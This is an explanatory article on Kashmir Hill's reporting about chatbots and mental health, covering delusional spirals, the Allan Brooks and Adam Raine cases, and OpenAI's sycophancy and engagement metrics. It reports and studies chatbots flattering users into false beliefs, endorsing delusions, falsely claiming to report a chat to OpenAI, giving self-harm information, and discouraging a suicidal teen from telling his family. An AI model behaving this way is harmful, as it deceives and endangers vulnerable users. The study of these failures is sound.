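# Kashmir Hill's Interviews on Chatbots and Mental Health

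## The interviews and the reporting behind them

Kashmir Hill is a features writer at the New York Times who covers technology and privacy. In 2025 she published a series of articles about people whose long conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, ended in delusion, dependence or suicide, and she discussed the articles on podcasts and public radio. She uses the term *delusional spiral* for one pattern in them, in which a user comes to believe something untrue over a long conversation and loses touch with reality. Many journalists prefer "AI psychosis", an informal label rather than a medical diagnosis, for delusions or mania linked to chatbot use. Hill said in *When Chatbots Break Our Minds, With Kashmir Hill* (2025), an episode of the Atlantic's technology podcast Galaxy Brain, that she does not use that label.

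Hill had written about privacy and security for some twenty years before she began reporting on chatbots. Her book *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023) is about the facial recognition company Clearview AI. In 2024 she reported that General Motors was collecting data on how its customers drove and selling it to firms that supplied insurers. She recalled in Fresh Air's *What happens when artificial intelligence quietly reshapes our lives?* that the drivers found out when their premiums went up. In her chatbot stories, too, she finds people whom an ordinary product has affected in ways they did not know were possible.

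Hill first approached chatbots through an experiment in the autumn of 2024, when she let AI tools decide for a week what her family ate, what she wore, how to cut her hair and what colour to paint her office. In The New York Times' *What Trump 2.0 Means for Tech + A.I. Made Me Basic* (2024), an episode of the technology podcast Hard Fork, she explained that she had hardly used such tools before and wanted to know what all the money going into them would buy. She had drawn up a long list of specialised apps but mostly used ChatGPT, which was the most flexible and, she later said, the most fun. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, replied that the experiment was a bad idea.

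Nothing went badly wrong that week. Hill liked the paint but felt like a duller version of herself. In voice mode, ChatGPT had proposed the name Spark for itself, and her young daughters kept asking to talk to Spark afterwards. One day they asked what its favourite food was, and it said pizza, because pizza is gooey and cheesy. Hill told Galaxy Brain that she felt a "visceral reaction of horror" and thought it should have answered that it was a large language model and did not eat.

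In January 2025 Hill (2025) described a far stronger attachment in the Times. A 28-year-old woman who goes by Ayrin had spent months in a romantic and sexual relationship with a ChatGPT persona called Leo. Ayrin was married and outgoing, had plenty of friends, and knew that Leo was not real, but she was in love. On Fresh Air, in about May 2025, Hill said the relationship was still going strong when they last spoke. Her follow-up article in December dates the end earlier. According to the passage in FlowingData's *Falling out of love with a chatbot* (2025), Ayrin was barely using ChatGPT by the end of March, though she still paid $200 a month for it. She had feelings for a man who also had an AI partner, and she told her husband she wanted a divorce. Hill may have last spoken to her some weeks before the Fresh Air interview. Much of this reporting depends on what users chose to tell Hill and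 when they told her.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each word fragment that might come next. The software picks one of the likely fragments, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply is complete. The starting text, which engineers call the *context*, includes the user's latest message and the earlier conversation. So when a user talks for hours about living in a simulation, those messages become part of the text the model uses to generate its next reply.

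In a further stage of training, people compare answers to the same question and choose the best, and the company adjusts the model to give more answers like it. On *Fresh Air*, Hill traced the chatbots' sycophancy, or habit of flattery and agreement, to this stage.

Hill calls a chatbot a "word generator" or "fancy autocomplete". This describes the mechanism fairly, but it is easy to misread as a judgment of the results, which are often good. She photographs discoloured grout in her shower and gets useful advice about it. In The Verge's *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025), she said the difficulty is that someone who has had sound answers about the house or a legal case has little reason to suspect the next one, about a great discovery. ChatGPT produces fiction and advice by the same procedure and in the same confident prose, and Hill thinks many of the people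 she interviewed had slipped into role play with it without noticing.

### The emails

Hill received a few odd messages early in 2025, and in March they began to arrive steadily. Some strangers wrote that they had discovered a conscious AI. Others wrote that technology billionaires were building bunkers because AI would end the world, and that they themselves had a plan to save it. Hill was used to strange mail, but not to senders saying that ChatGPT had told them to contact her.

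For the first month or so of messages, Hill tried to reach everyone who had written to her, by phone or on Zoom, and asked to see transcripts. The delusions differed, but the conversations followed a similar pattern. Users believed they had discovered something amazing and asked the chatbot what to do about it. It suggested telling the world by contacting reporters, and gave them a list that included Hill. Some of the people she reached already had doubts. One mother had talked with ChatGPT for six hours while up at night breastfeeding, and was no longer sure about the theory that came out of it. Others still believed, and some got angry when Hill questioned them.

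Hill was surprised by how stable many of the people she interviewed seemed. They had jobs and families and, she told The Verge, no earlier mental health problems "as far as I know", though a reporter cannot rule out an undiagnosed condition over the telephone. At least one person she has written about, a Florida man named Alexander Taylor, did have a diagnosis of schizophrenia. He fell in love with a character that emerged while he was writing a novel with ChatGPT, and he later died.

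Her inbox is also an unusual sample, because it consists of people whom a chatbot told to contact a journalist. When Charlie Warzel, the host of Galaxy Brain, asked about users whom chatbots had helped, Hill answered that they might well be out there, but ChatGPT was not telling them to email her. The messages are good evidence that the pattern recurs among people who have never met, and Hayden Field, who interviewed Hill for The Verge, had been getting similar ones for months. But the messages don't show how common the pattern is, and Hill said she most wanted to find that out next.

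Some messages were not delusional but came from people with an ordinary grievance, such as a wrong charge from a technology company. ChatGPT had apparently persuaded them that the matter was a national scandal, and had then written the email for them. Hill said she was almost more scared of these messages, because the writers were sane and were handing over their judgement bit by bit.

### Allan Brooks

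A common response to Hill's first article about the delusions, in June 2025, was to assume that the people in it must have been ill beforehand. She wanted a case that would test this, and in August she and her colleague Dylan Freedman published the story of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives outside Toronto. Brooks was divorced, with three children, a steady job and friends he talked to every day. Hill told The Jordan Harbinger Show that the therapist he saw afterwards said he did not have a mental illness.

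Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his son watched a video about memorising 300 digits of it. The conversation moved on to mathematics in general, and when Brooks remarked that numbers ought to include time, ChatGPT called the idea brilliant and offered to name the theory. Over the following days, the claims about the theory grew. At first it was supposed to transform logistics, and then to break the encryption that protects the internet, so he needed to warn the National Security Agency. Later it was supposed to let him talk to animals and build a force-field vest. His friends believed it too because ChatGPT had confirmed it, and they planned to set up a laboratory together and get rich.

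Brooks repeatedly questioned what ChatGPT told him. Hill and Freedman counted more than 50 times that he asked for a reality check. When he pointed out that he had never finished high school, ChatGPT replied that many people without a diploma had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. When he asked whether he was crazy, it assured him that he was not. The reporters worked from his full transcript of about 3,000 pages, using AI tools to help search it, and sent parts to Terence Tao, a leading mathematician. Tao confirmed that there was no real mathematics behind the impressive words.

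The episode took up 300 hours over 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day. That is about twice the six to eight hours a day that Hill usually gives for the heaviest users in her stories.

Brooks stopped believing in his theory in a single day. ChatGPT had urged him to show his findings to experts, and he turned to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which he had access to through his job. Gemini replied that the story sounded like an AI hallucination (a confident falsehood) and had almost no chance of being true. It also gave him questions to ask ChatGPT, and after a few exchanges ChatGPT replied that the whole thing was made up. This is evidence that chatbots aren't always wrong about such things. Gemini works in the same general way as ChatGPT, but Brooks came to it with a summary of his theory, and its context held none of his three weeks of enthusiastic conversation with ChatGPT.

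### Adam Raine

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old from Orange County, California. He started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the autumn of 2024. Soon he was discussing politics, philosophy, girls and his family with it, and uploading pages of the novels he was reading. He also wrote about feeling that life had no meaning. He had been known for pranks, but his family had noticed that he had become more serious, and he had some health problems. They did not know how much he was suffering or that he was spending hours a day with a chatbot.

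In March 2025 he began attempting suicide, and he told ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT gave him the number of a crisis line several times, but at other times it provided information that could help him harm himself, or discouraged him from confiding in his family. Late that month he asked whether he should leave a sign of what he was planning in view, so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT advised against it. He died on 11 April.

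His father searched his phone for an explanation, expecting to find it in text messages or social media. When he opened ChatGPT, he concluded that it had been his son's best friend. By the time Hill visited the parents, they had printed out the conversations and sorted them by month. The piles were small until March, when the stack was thicker than *Moby-Dick*, Hill told Galaxy Brain. April's was also huge, though he was alive for only the first eleven days of the month.

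The parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August 2025, alleging defective design and failure to warn of the risks. OpenAI denies the allegations, though it has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. By December, relatives had filed four more wrongful death suits connected with suicides. The Raine transcripts are strong evidence of what the boy read on his screen, but they can't show whether he would have lived without it.

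### Hill on the air

Hill's first broadcasts about chatbots came before any of this. On 25 February 2025, the Times's news podcast, The Daily, told Ayrin's story in The New York Times' *She Fell in Love With ChatGPT. Like, Actual Love. With Sex* (2025). It updated the story on 31 December in The New York Times' *She Fell in Love With ChatGPT* (2025). Hard Fork is not known to have interviewed Hill about the delusion reporting. The listing from The New York Times for an August 2025 episode includes the Brooks article as further reading, but the episode's only guest is Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI company Perplexity.

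The Fresh Air interview, from about May 2025, dealt mainly with AI in universities, but Hill also said she was starting to see users with "I guess, delusional tendencies" whose beliefs the chatbots reinforced. By September, after many more interviews, she had changed her mind about who was at risk. She was telling audiences that people with no such history could be drawn in, and her main example was the Brooks story.

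On the same programme, Hill disclosed that The Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles without permission to train their models. She said she has to mention this whenever she talks or writes about either company. The suit is about copyright, not harm to users. Still, her employer is in court against the company she criticises most, so a listener may fairly want evidence beyond her word. In the Brooks case, the transcript and Tao's reading of it provide such evidence.

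Hill gave most of her interviews about delusion and suicide after the Raine lawsuit. On 9 September she appeared with Jeff Horwitz of Reuters on KQED's *Your AI Chatbot Is Designed to Keep You Talking*, an edition of the San Francisco station's Forum. Horwitz had reported on a vulnerable man whom one of Meta's chatbot personas convinced to "meet" in person, so the discussion covered more than OpenAI. On 16 September she told the Brooks and Raine stories on The Daily. Two days later, on The Verge's podcast Decoder, she gave her fullest account of the emails and discussed remedies at length. She had recorded that interview on the day the US Federal Trade Commission announced an inquiry into chatbot companies. WBUR's *AI chatbots are a growing part of our lives* (2025), a nine-minute segment of the public radio programme Here & Now, was about people whom chatbots had convinced that their world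 was not real. It aired on 29 September and again on 10 October.

The Jordan Harbinger Show has the most detailed retelling of how Brooks's conversation escalated, but it doesn't always make clear whose reporting is being discussed. Harbinger said Hill had written an article about a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks with a chatbot; asked about the case, she said only that she had heard of it. When he brought up a man who had killed his mother and himself, she credited the story to the Wall Street Journal and added that the man had a documented mental illness. Hill also appeared on TechStuff's *AI Induced Psychosis w/ Kashmir Hill*, on the Washington news station WTOP and with the consumer-technology broadcaster Kim Komando. Fresh Air publishes its own transcript, but the available transcripts for several of the other interviews are machine-generated. They misspell Raine as "Rain",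 and quotations from them may be off by a word or two.

The last of the 2025 interviews to add new material was Galaxy Brain, which Hill recorded on 1 December and the Atlantic released on 5 December. She had just co-written a long article on how OpenAI shaped ChatGPT's behaviour, and for the first time she could discuss users' stories alongside accounts from people who had worked at the company. Warzel opened the programme with OpenAI's response to the article, in which the company said it takes the risks seriously and has robust safeguards.

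## Why long conversations go wrong

Hill attributes what happened to Brooks and the others to flattery that builds on itself. Chatbots learn to flatter from human ratings, and she told The Verge that flattery appeals to everyone, including her. One flattering reply does little harm, but it stays in the context. A user who reads that his idea is remarkable writes back with more excitement, and the chatbot bases its next reply on both messages. Hill calls this a feedback loop. If someone writes about dark thoughts, the replies may get darker too.

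Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, read the Brooks transcript for Hill and Freedman's August 2025 article and compared chatbots to improvising actors, who accept whatever a partner has just made up and add to it. (Toner was on OpenAI's board until she and others tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman.) By the time the story was about an earth-shattering new kind of mathematics, Toner said, it would have been "pretty lame" for ChatGPT to tell Brooks to get some sleep and talk to a friend. Hill uses the comparison in interviews and adds that people mistake the improvisation for advice from an authority.

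Around midnight, eight hours after his question about pi, Brooks asked ChatGPT to be honest about whether he sounded delusional. It replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked how that could be, when he hadn't even graduated from high school. This was a sensible objection, since people without training very rarely overturn a branch of mathematics. ChatGPT treated his lack of schooling as a point in his favour, replying that formal education often teaches people what to think, while he was asking whether the whole framework was missing something.

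That answer became part of the conversation, and ChatGPT dealt with Brooks's later doubts in the same way. When the security experts he had written to did not respond, ChatGPT told him they were silent because his findings were so serious. When he asked, near the end, whether they were just feeding a fantasy back to each other, it replied that his asking showed he was sane. Nobody can prove that the answer about schooling caused the later ones, because ChatGPT might have flattered him anyway. But each later answer fit what ChatGPT had already told him and gave him one less reason to stop.

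Hill also describes the technology as a mirror of its user, which understates ChatGPT's role. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million, so ChatGPT wrote most of the text that shaped its replies. It also came up with many of the wilder applications.

### Evidence for the feedback loop

Steven Adler led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. In October 2025 he published an analysis of the Brooks transcript. He ran automated classifiers, which OpenAI had helped develop, over a sample of 200 messages. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was special. Adler also found that ChatGPT had told Brooks it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do.

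*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. It found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, using a broad definition that includes simply restating a user's point to show understanding. On a narrower measure, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. An AI model labelled the messages and agreed with human judges 78% of the time, so these figures are approximate.

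*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from the same project to test whether delusional messages from either the user or the chatbot make such messages from the other more likely. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs far better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of messages, compared with 15.3% for users.

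This is the most direct support for Hill's feedback loop. But everyone in the logs had already come to harm, so the result can't show how often ordinary conversations go this way. The sample also isn't fully independent of the journalism, because reporters referred some participants and some had already appeared in prominent news stories.

### Safeguards and memory

Chatbots also have safeguards, the training and filters that companies add to prevent harmful replies. After Adam Raine's death, OpenAI told Hill that the safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. Hill was not surprised, because Ayrin, the woman who fell in love with ChatGPT, had told her months earlier that it would take part in erotic role play if she talked to it long enough, which OpenAI's rules did not allow at the time.

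OpenAI's statement does not explain why this happens. Hill infers that the history of the conversation comes to outweigh the safety training. That is plausible, partly because of how companies train and test their models. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, point out that both often rely on isolated messages. A model receives one message from a person in crisis, and someone grades the reply. A model can do well at this and still miss a decline that takes place over weeks. Hill said on Galaxy Brain that experts who tested ChatGPT after OpenAI's later changes told her it had become better at recognising distress in a single message, but still did poorly when the signs were spread over a long conversation.

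The industry calls getting a chatbot to break its rules "jailbreaking", a word Hill dislikes. Jailbreaking a smartphone took some technical skill, and the owner knew he was tampering with it, whereas people can jailbreak a chatbot just by continuing to talk to it. She jokes that the chatbot is already sitting outside the jail. The term makes a weakness of the product sound like something the user did to it. Her objection applies best to someone like Brooks, who was not trying to get around any rules, while Ayrin knew she was coaxing ChatGPT past one.

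Hill suspects that memory, the feature that carries details from past chats into new ones, makes all this worse. OpenAI introduced a version that worked across chats in early 2025 and turned it on by default. As Toner put it, a fresh chat is not really fresh. Some of the people Hill interviewed had never heard of the feature, so when they opened a new chat and found the same apparent being still there, they took this as proof that it was conscious. After Brooks stopped believing, ChatGPT told him it had made up a heroic story because he was down about his divorce. He had forgotten telling it some of those details. Hill doubts that it had that motive, and compares the effect to a psychic's parlour trick.

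There is still little evidence on whether memory contributes to delusional chats. Hill and Freedman noted that reports of these chats seemed to increase after ChatGPT gained the memory feature, but ChatGPT was also becoming more flattering in those months, so the timing isn't enough to separate the two possible causes.

### The test with Gemini and Claude

Hill and Freedman also tested whether other chatbots would have behaved better. They gave excerpts of the Brooks conversation to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had each write the next reply. In one excerpt, Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the work and had not eaten that day. Both models praised his devotion, affirmed his belief in his breakthrough and told him to eat, much as ChatGPT had. The reporters found the same pattern wherever in the conversation the models started, and concluded that the problem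 was not confined to ChatGPT.

The test was small, covering two models and one man's conversation, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time. The earlier replies came from ChatGPT, so the models were continuing a story that another system had built. The test can't show that Claude or Gemini would have got from a question about pi to a force-field vest on their own.

In late 2025, Sterna and colleagues filled part of that gap by sending the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, to fifteen models. Each model built up its own side of the conversation. The messages came from an invented man, stressed, isolated and short of sleep, whose suspicions about technology grew into psychotic ideas. Claude Opus 4 did not begin to treat this as a possible mental health problem until day 24, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Hill and Freedman had used the same two models, so their conclusion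 holds up well for the chatbots of mid-2025.

Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said that chatbots can find it hard to recognise when a long conversation has become absurd, according to the article excerpt in Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025). Anthropic was trying to make Claude more critical of users' theories and more alert to grandiose thoughts.

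### Whether newer models still weaken

Newer models do much better than GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind most of Hill's cases, but conversation length still affects at least some of them. The best evidence comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions, gave them to newer models up to a given user message, and scored the replies. GPT-5.4 produced delusional content, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious, in 15.6% of replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o on the same material. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison than the original replies, which scored 86.2%, because the researchers had picked those passages for being bad.

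They then put more of the original conversation before each stretch. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Every 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional content by about four percentage points. Flattery did not clearly increase. The effect of length remained after the researchers controlled for what the chatbot's earlier replies contained, which gives some support to Hill's inference about conversation history.

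Some of their evidence also supports Toner's comparison. One of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, writes out its reasoning before it replies, and it often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as role play or creative writing. In one case it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was "alive".

Other studies have found models that become more careful as a conversation goes on. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London gave five models a simulated delusional user, and the safer models grew more cautious the longer the chats went on, according to a 404 Media report quoted in Slashdot's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User To Test Chatbot Safety*. In the 30-day script used by Sterna and colleagues, the three Claude 4.5 models raised mental health concerns between day 3 and day 6, and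 advised the man to step away from the chatbot on most of the remaining days. GPT-5.1 Instant raised concerns on day 7 but never advised him to step away. Sterna and colleagues ran only one conversation per model, and they thought Claude Haiku 4.5, the quickest to raise concerns, treated the man as ill too soon.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models were working from different contexts. *DelusionEval* gave them conversations already full of another chatbot's encouragement. In the 30-day script, if a model's early replies expressed concern, those replies stayed in its context. The feedback loop can therefore probably help the user too, if the model's first replies are sceptical.

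Much also depends on which model a person uses. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated 16-turn conversations with users who were both distressed and delusional. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns, while Llama-3.3-70B, which anyone can download, did so in 41%. The failures were associated with accepting users' premises rather than with sympathy for their feelings, so a chatbot can be kind to users without agreeing with them.

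Sixteen turns is far fewer than Brooks's roughly 5,000 exchanges, and *DelusionEval* did not test memory. Companies have released newer models since. The weakness that OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 has shrunk in the best models, but it may not be gone.

### Prior illness and the right name

Hill says that many of the people she interviewed had no known psychiatric history. Clinicians who stress existing vulnerability have a strong reply, because everyone with a psychotic or bipolar disorder has a first episode, and until then their medical record may be clean. Mania keeps people awake, talking and full of grand ideas, so spending 14 hours a day with a chatbot could be a symptom of illness as well as a cause. ChatGPT also had 700 million weekly users by August 2025, and some of them would have had a first episode that year whatever it replied.

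Hill and Freedman's own article contains evidence for this view. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who read hundreds of pages of the Brooks chats, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. Brooks was eating and sleeping too little, and his thoughts were racing. He was also using cannabis, which can cause psychosis, and he used more as his stress grew.

But Brooks had smoked for decades without psychological trouble, and his therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. The standard American diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change despite conflicting evidence. Brooks kept asking for conflicting evidence, and gave up his belief within a day of getting some. His friends believed in the theory too, and they are unlikely to have all been manic. A simpler explanation for much of what happened is that a source they trusted kept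 telling them something false. Kartik Chandra and colleagues argued in a 2026 simulation study that a sycophantic chatbot could draw even a perfectly rational person into a delusional spiral.

The two explanations are compatible. Vasan herself said that ChatGPT had turned a "little spark" into a full-blown fire, and that no one is free from risk. Hill accepts that loneliness and a lot of free time contribute, and that some people are more susceptible than others. Sterna and colleagues cite evidence that first episodes of psychosis are unusually common among the reported cases, which fits both Hill's observation and the clinicians' reply to it. Hill's reporting does show that people with no history of mental illness can still become ill. To find out how many people became ill because of a chatbot, researchers would need to compare heavy users with similar people who don't use one. Collections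 of cases can't provide that number, and the clinicians writing in Psychiatric Times (2025) called their own list of chatbot harms "necessarily anecdotal".

This uncertainty is one reason to be careful with the term "AI psychosis". The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* uses it for both new delusions and existing ones that chatbots deepen, which blurs the disputed distinction between them. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) raises objections to treating AI psychosis as a new diagnosis. Moore, Anthis and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", because delusions are a symptom, while psychosis is a wider condition that can also include hallucinations and disorganised thought.

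Hill avoids the term for a more practical reason, which is that it does not cover all her cases. Raine was suicidal and Brooks believed he was a genius, but both spent hours a day with ChatGPT for weeks. She regards addiction as the wider problem, though that is also a clinical term, and long hours alone don't establish it. She is not always strict about terms, and said on The Verge's podcast that people in delusional spirals have "essentially psychotic breakdowns".

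### Ordinary users

Hill also worries about people who never have a breakdown. On the same podcast, she mentioned technology executives who thought they were solving problems in quantum physics with a chatbot, though they had no experience in the field. She thought they were in a delusional spiral without knowing it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a distance, but flattery can clearly mislead people who know the technology well.

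Hill told Galaxy Brain that she fears one of two futures. In one, everybody gets similar advice and writes in the same style, until people can't tell who wrote the emails in their inbox. Her evidence for this is mostly a week when chatbots made her decisions. In the other, chatbots adapt so closely to each person that people drift away from one another. Hill compares this to celebrities and billionaires, some of whom become eccentric and antisocial when surrounded by yes-men who call their every idea brilliant.

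The second fear has some experimental support. In a March 2026 study in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more. Hill, however, told Warzel that she might be "totally wrong" about both futures.

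## Engagement and company responsibility

Hill's account of how ChatGPT came to flatter people so much, and of what OpenAI knew about it, became firmer over the autumn of 2025. In September she told The Verge that the companies had designed chatbots to agree with people but had not studied how this affects someone who talks to one for hours every day. Hayden Field asked whether she believed the companies when they said they were surprised by how attached users had become. Hill answered that she would find their surprise surprising. She thought they would have noticed if they were really looking, so perhaps they weren't looking.

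By December, Hill was making a more specific accusation against OpenAI. She told Galaxy Brain that the company knew ChatGPT was too sycophantic and knew the problem went beyond the one update it publicly withdrew in April, but left a sycophantic version in place until August. Between the two interviews, Hill and a Times colleague, Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

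### The April update

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders began getting emails in March 2025 similar to those Hill was getting. The senders said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman passed the emails on to senior colleagues to investigate.

Meanwhile, engineers were preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. They made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In a routine A/B test, they then gave these to some users to see which did best. A version that staff called HH won. Users preferred its replies and, four employees said, were more likely to come back to it every day.

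HH still had to go through what the company called a "vibe check", in which Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried out each update. A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway on Friday 25 April. Users began complaining right away, and one got it to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it.

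The withdrawal was public and embarrassing, but in December Hill criticised OpenAI's choice of replacement. The company went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman wrote on X that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it did not want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. GG was again the default for hundreds of millions of people, and the less validating GPT-5 did not replace GPT-4o until August.

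Altman's post is strong evidence that OpenAI knew GG was sycophantic, but weaker evidence that it knew the sycophancy was dangerous. The company could have found the flattery annoying without realising that some customers were ending up in hospital.

Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released HH to everyone, so that release cannot have contributed to his death. If ChatGPT's flattery did contribute, it most likely came from GG and earlier versions, which OpenAI never withdrew as publicly as it did HH. Hill told Galaxy Brain that the sycophancy problem goes back further than March.

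OpenAI's teams looked for the cause and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked when training HH. Hill describes this as part of a longer pattern, in which the company discovered that people use a model more when it is trained on replies users like. User approval therefore counted twice, first when engineers trained the candidate models and again when they chose between them. Hill's first article about delusions prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode, which points out that a model can exploit quirks in the people judging it, so that its answers look better without improving.

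OpenAI had already listed sycophancy among the behaviours ChatGPT should avoid. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, but OpenAI had not finished one. HH could therefore pass the formal safety evaluations even though the people who read its replies had doubts.

### Coming back every day

Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was controversial when OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. Some of his colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the company's products. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

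OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company treats return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. OpenAI also says it does not care about time spent, the measure social media companies are known for. Hill acknowledged on Galaxy Brain that the company has been careful to distinguish between return visits and time spent. But she said that everyone inside the company uses the metric of daily active users, the number of people who open the product on a given day, and she doubts that the distinction protects anyone. She argued that it is hard to train a chatbot so that people come back every day but don't stay for eight hours.

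A person who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a day counts as one daily active user, and so did Allan Brooks, who used it for 14 hours a day. In OpenAI's defence, keeping him up at night did not raise this count. It did not lower the count either, and making ChatGPT more pleasant to talk to may well bring back both kinds of user. Hill has shown that OpenAI wanted people to return daily and that flattery helped bring them back. She has not shown, and does not claim, that the company wanted anyone to talk to ChatGPT all day.

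In an interview for Hill's June 2025 article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned that advanced systems could destroy humanity, asked what a person slowly going insane looks like to a corporation. He answered, "an additional monthly user". The quotation comes from the excerpt that Longreads (2025) printed. On The Verge, Hill recalled it as "another daily user", which is closer to the measure she later criticised but differs from what the Times published.

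OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of suicidal thinking or psychological distress. So the company might hear of a user's breakdown only if someone wrote in about it, and meanwhile that person's use of the chatbot added to the usage figures.

Hill sees the history of social media repeating itself. ChatGPT became a mass product almost by accident, and OpenAI, which began as a research laboratory, hired thousands of people, many of them from technology companies that try to keep users on their screens. Hill said these hires brought their metrics with them. She also mentioned reports that OpenAI was starting to test advertising, which earns more the more often people come back. She compared a chatbot that adapts to its user with a personalised feed, since both can enclose people in a filter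 bubble. She sees speed as the main difference. The harms of social media took ten or fifteen years to unfold, and in twenty years of reporting she had never seen a technology hurt some of its users so quickly.

The comparison works well for the incentives, since the two industries share staff, measures and perhaps a source of revenue. The claim about speed is harder to judge, because some of the difference may be in how quickly people found the harm. By 2025 reporters, parents and lawyers had years of practice at noticing how apps affect people, and a chatbot leaves a complete written record of each conversation, which a grieving father can find on a phone.

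OpenAI still faced pressure to increase use after it understood the problem. In October 2025, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

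### Whether OpenAI should have seen it coming

Hill does not accuse OpenAI of malice. She told The Verge that she does not think it wants to make a product that "drives people crazy", and she said on Galaxy Brain that she thought it left GG in place because it did not realise how badly the model was affecting people. This is her interpretation, but she had just interviewed dozens of the company's staff.

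Hill thinks OpenAI should have known. Her main outside evidence is a 2023 paper in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, in which a psychiatrist predicted that chatbots would cause delusions in people susceptible to delusional thinking. He reasoned that it is disorienting to talk to something that seems human and intelligent while knowing that it is a machine. Hill said he "called it" two years early. Because his warning was about susceptible people, it is good evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen what happened to someone like Alexander Taylor, who had schizophrenia, but weaker evidence that it could have foreseen what happened to Brooks.

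Hill also read the early safety papers from AI companies and found hardly anything about this danger. The papers covered machines taking over, job losses, biological weapons and hacking. Their discussion of persuasion was about people using AI to write propaganda, and "over-reliance" referred to people forgetting how to think. Hill says the companies worried about people using chatbots to do damage, but not about chatbots harming their users. She suspects the companies might have caught the problem if they had had more mental health professionals, though she isn't sure. OpenAI hired its first full-time psychiatrist in March 2025.

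Hill said on the podcast that the company was unaware of the danger, but her own article contains evidence that some employees had seen it years earlier. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, an app called Replika was using OpenAI's technology to provide artificial companions. Many users fell in love with them, and some said they needed them to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Krueger tested how the technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others argued that it was risky to let Replika use it, while some colleagues replied that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

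OpenAI had later warnings too. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing search engine, which ran on OpenAI's technology, threatened users in long conversations and told a Times columnist that it loved him. In the autumn of 2024 OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people as they used it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or unhappy people may simply talk to a chatbot more, but it means OpenAI had a reason to watch its heaviest users closely before the spring of 2025.

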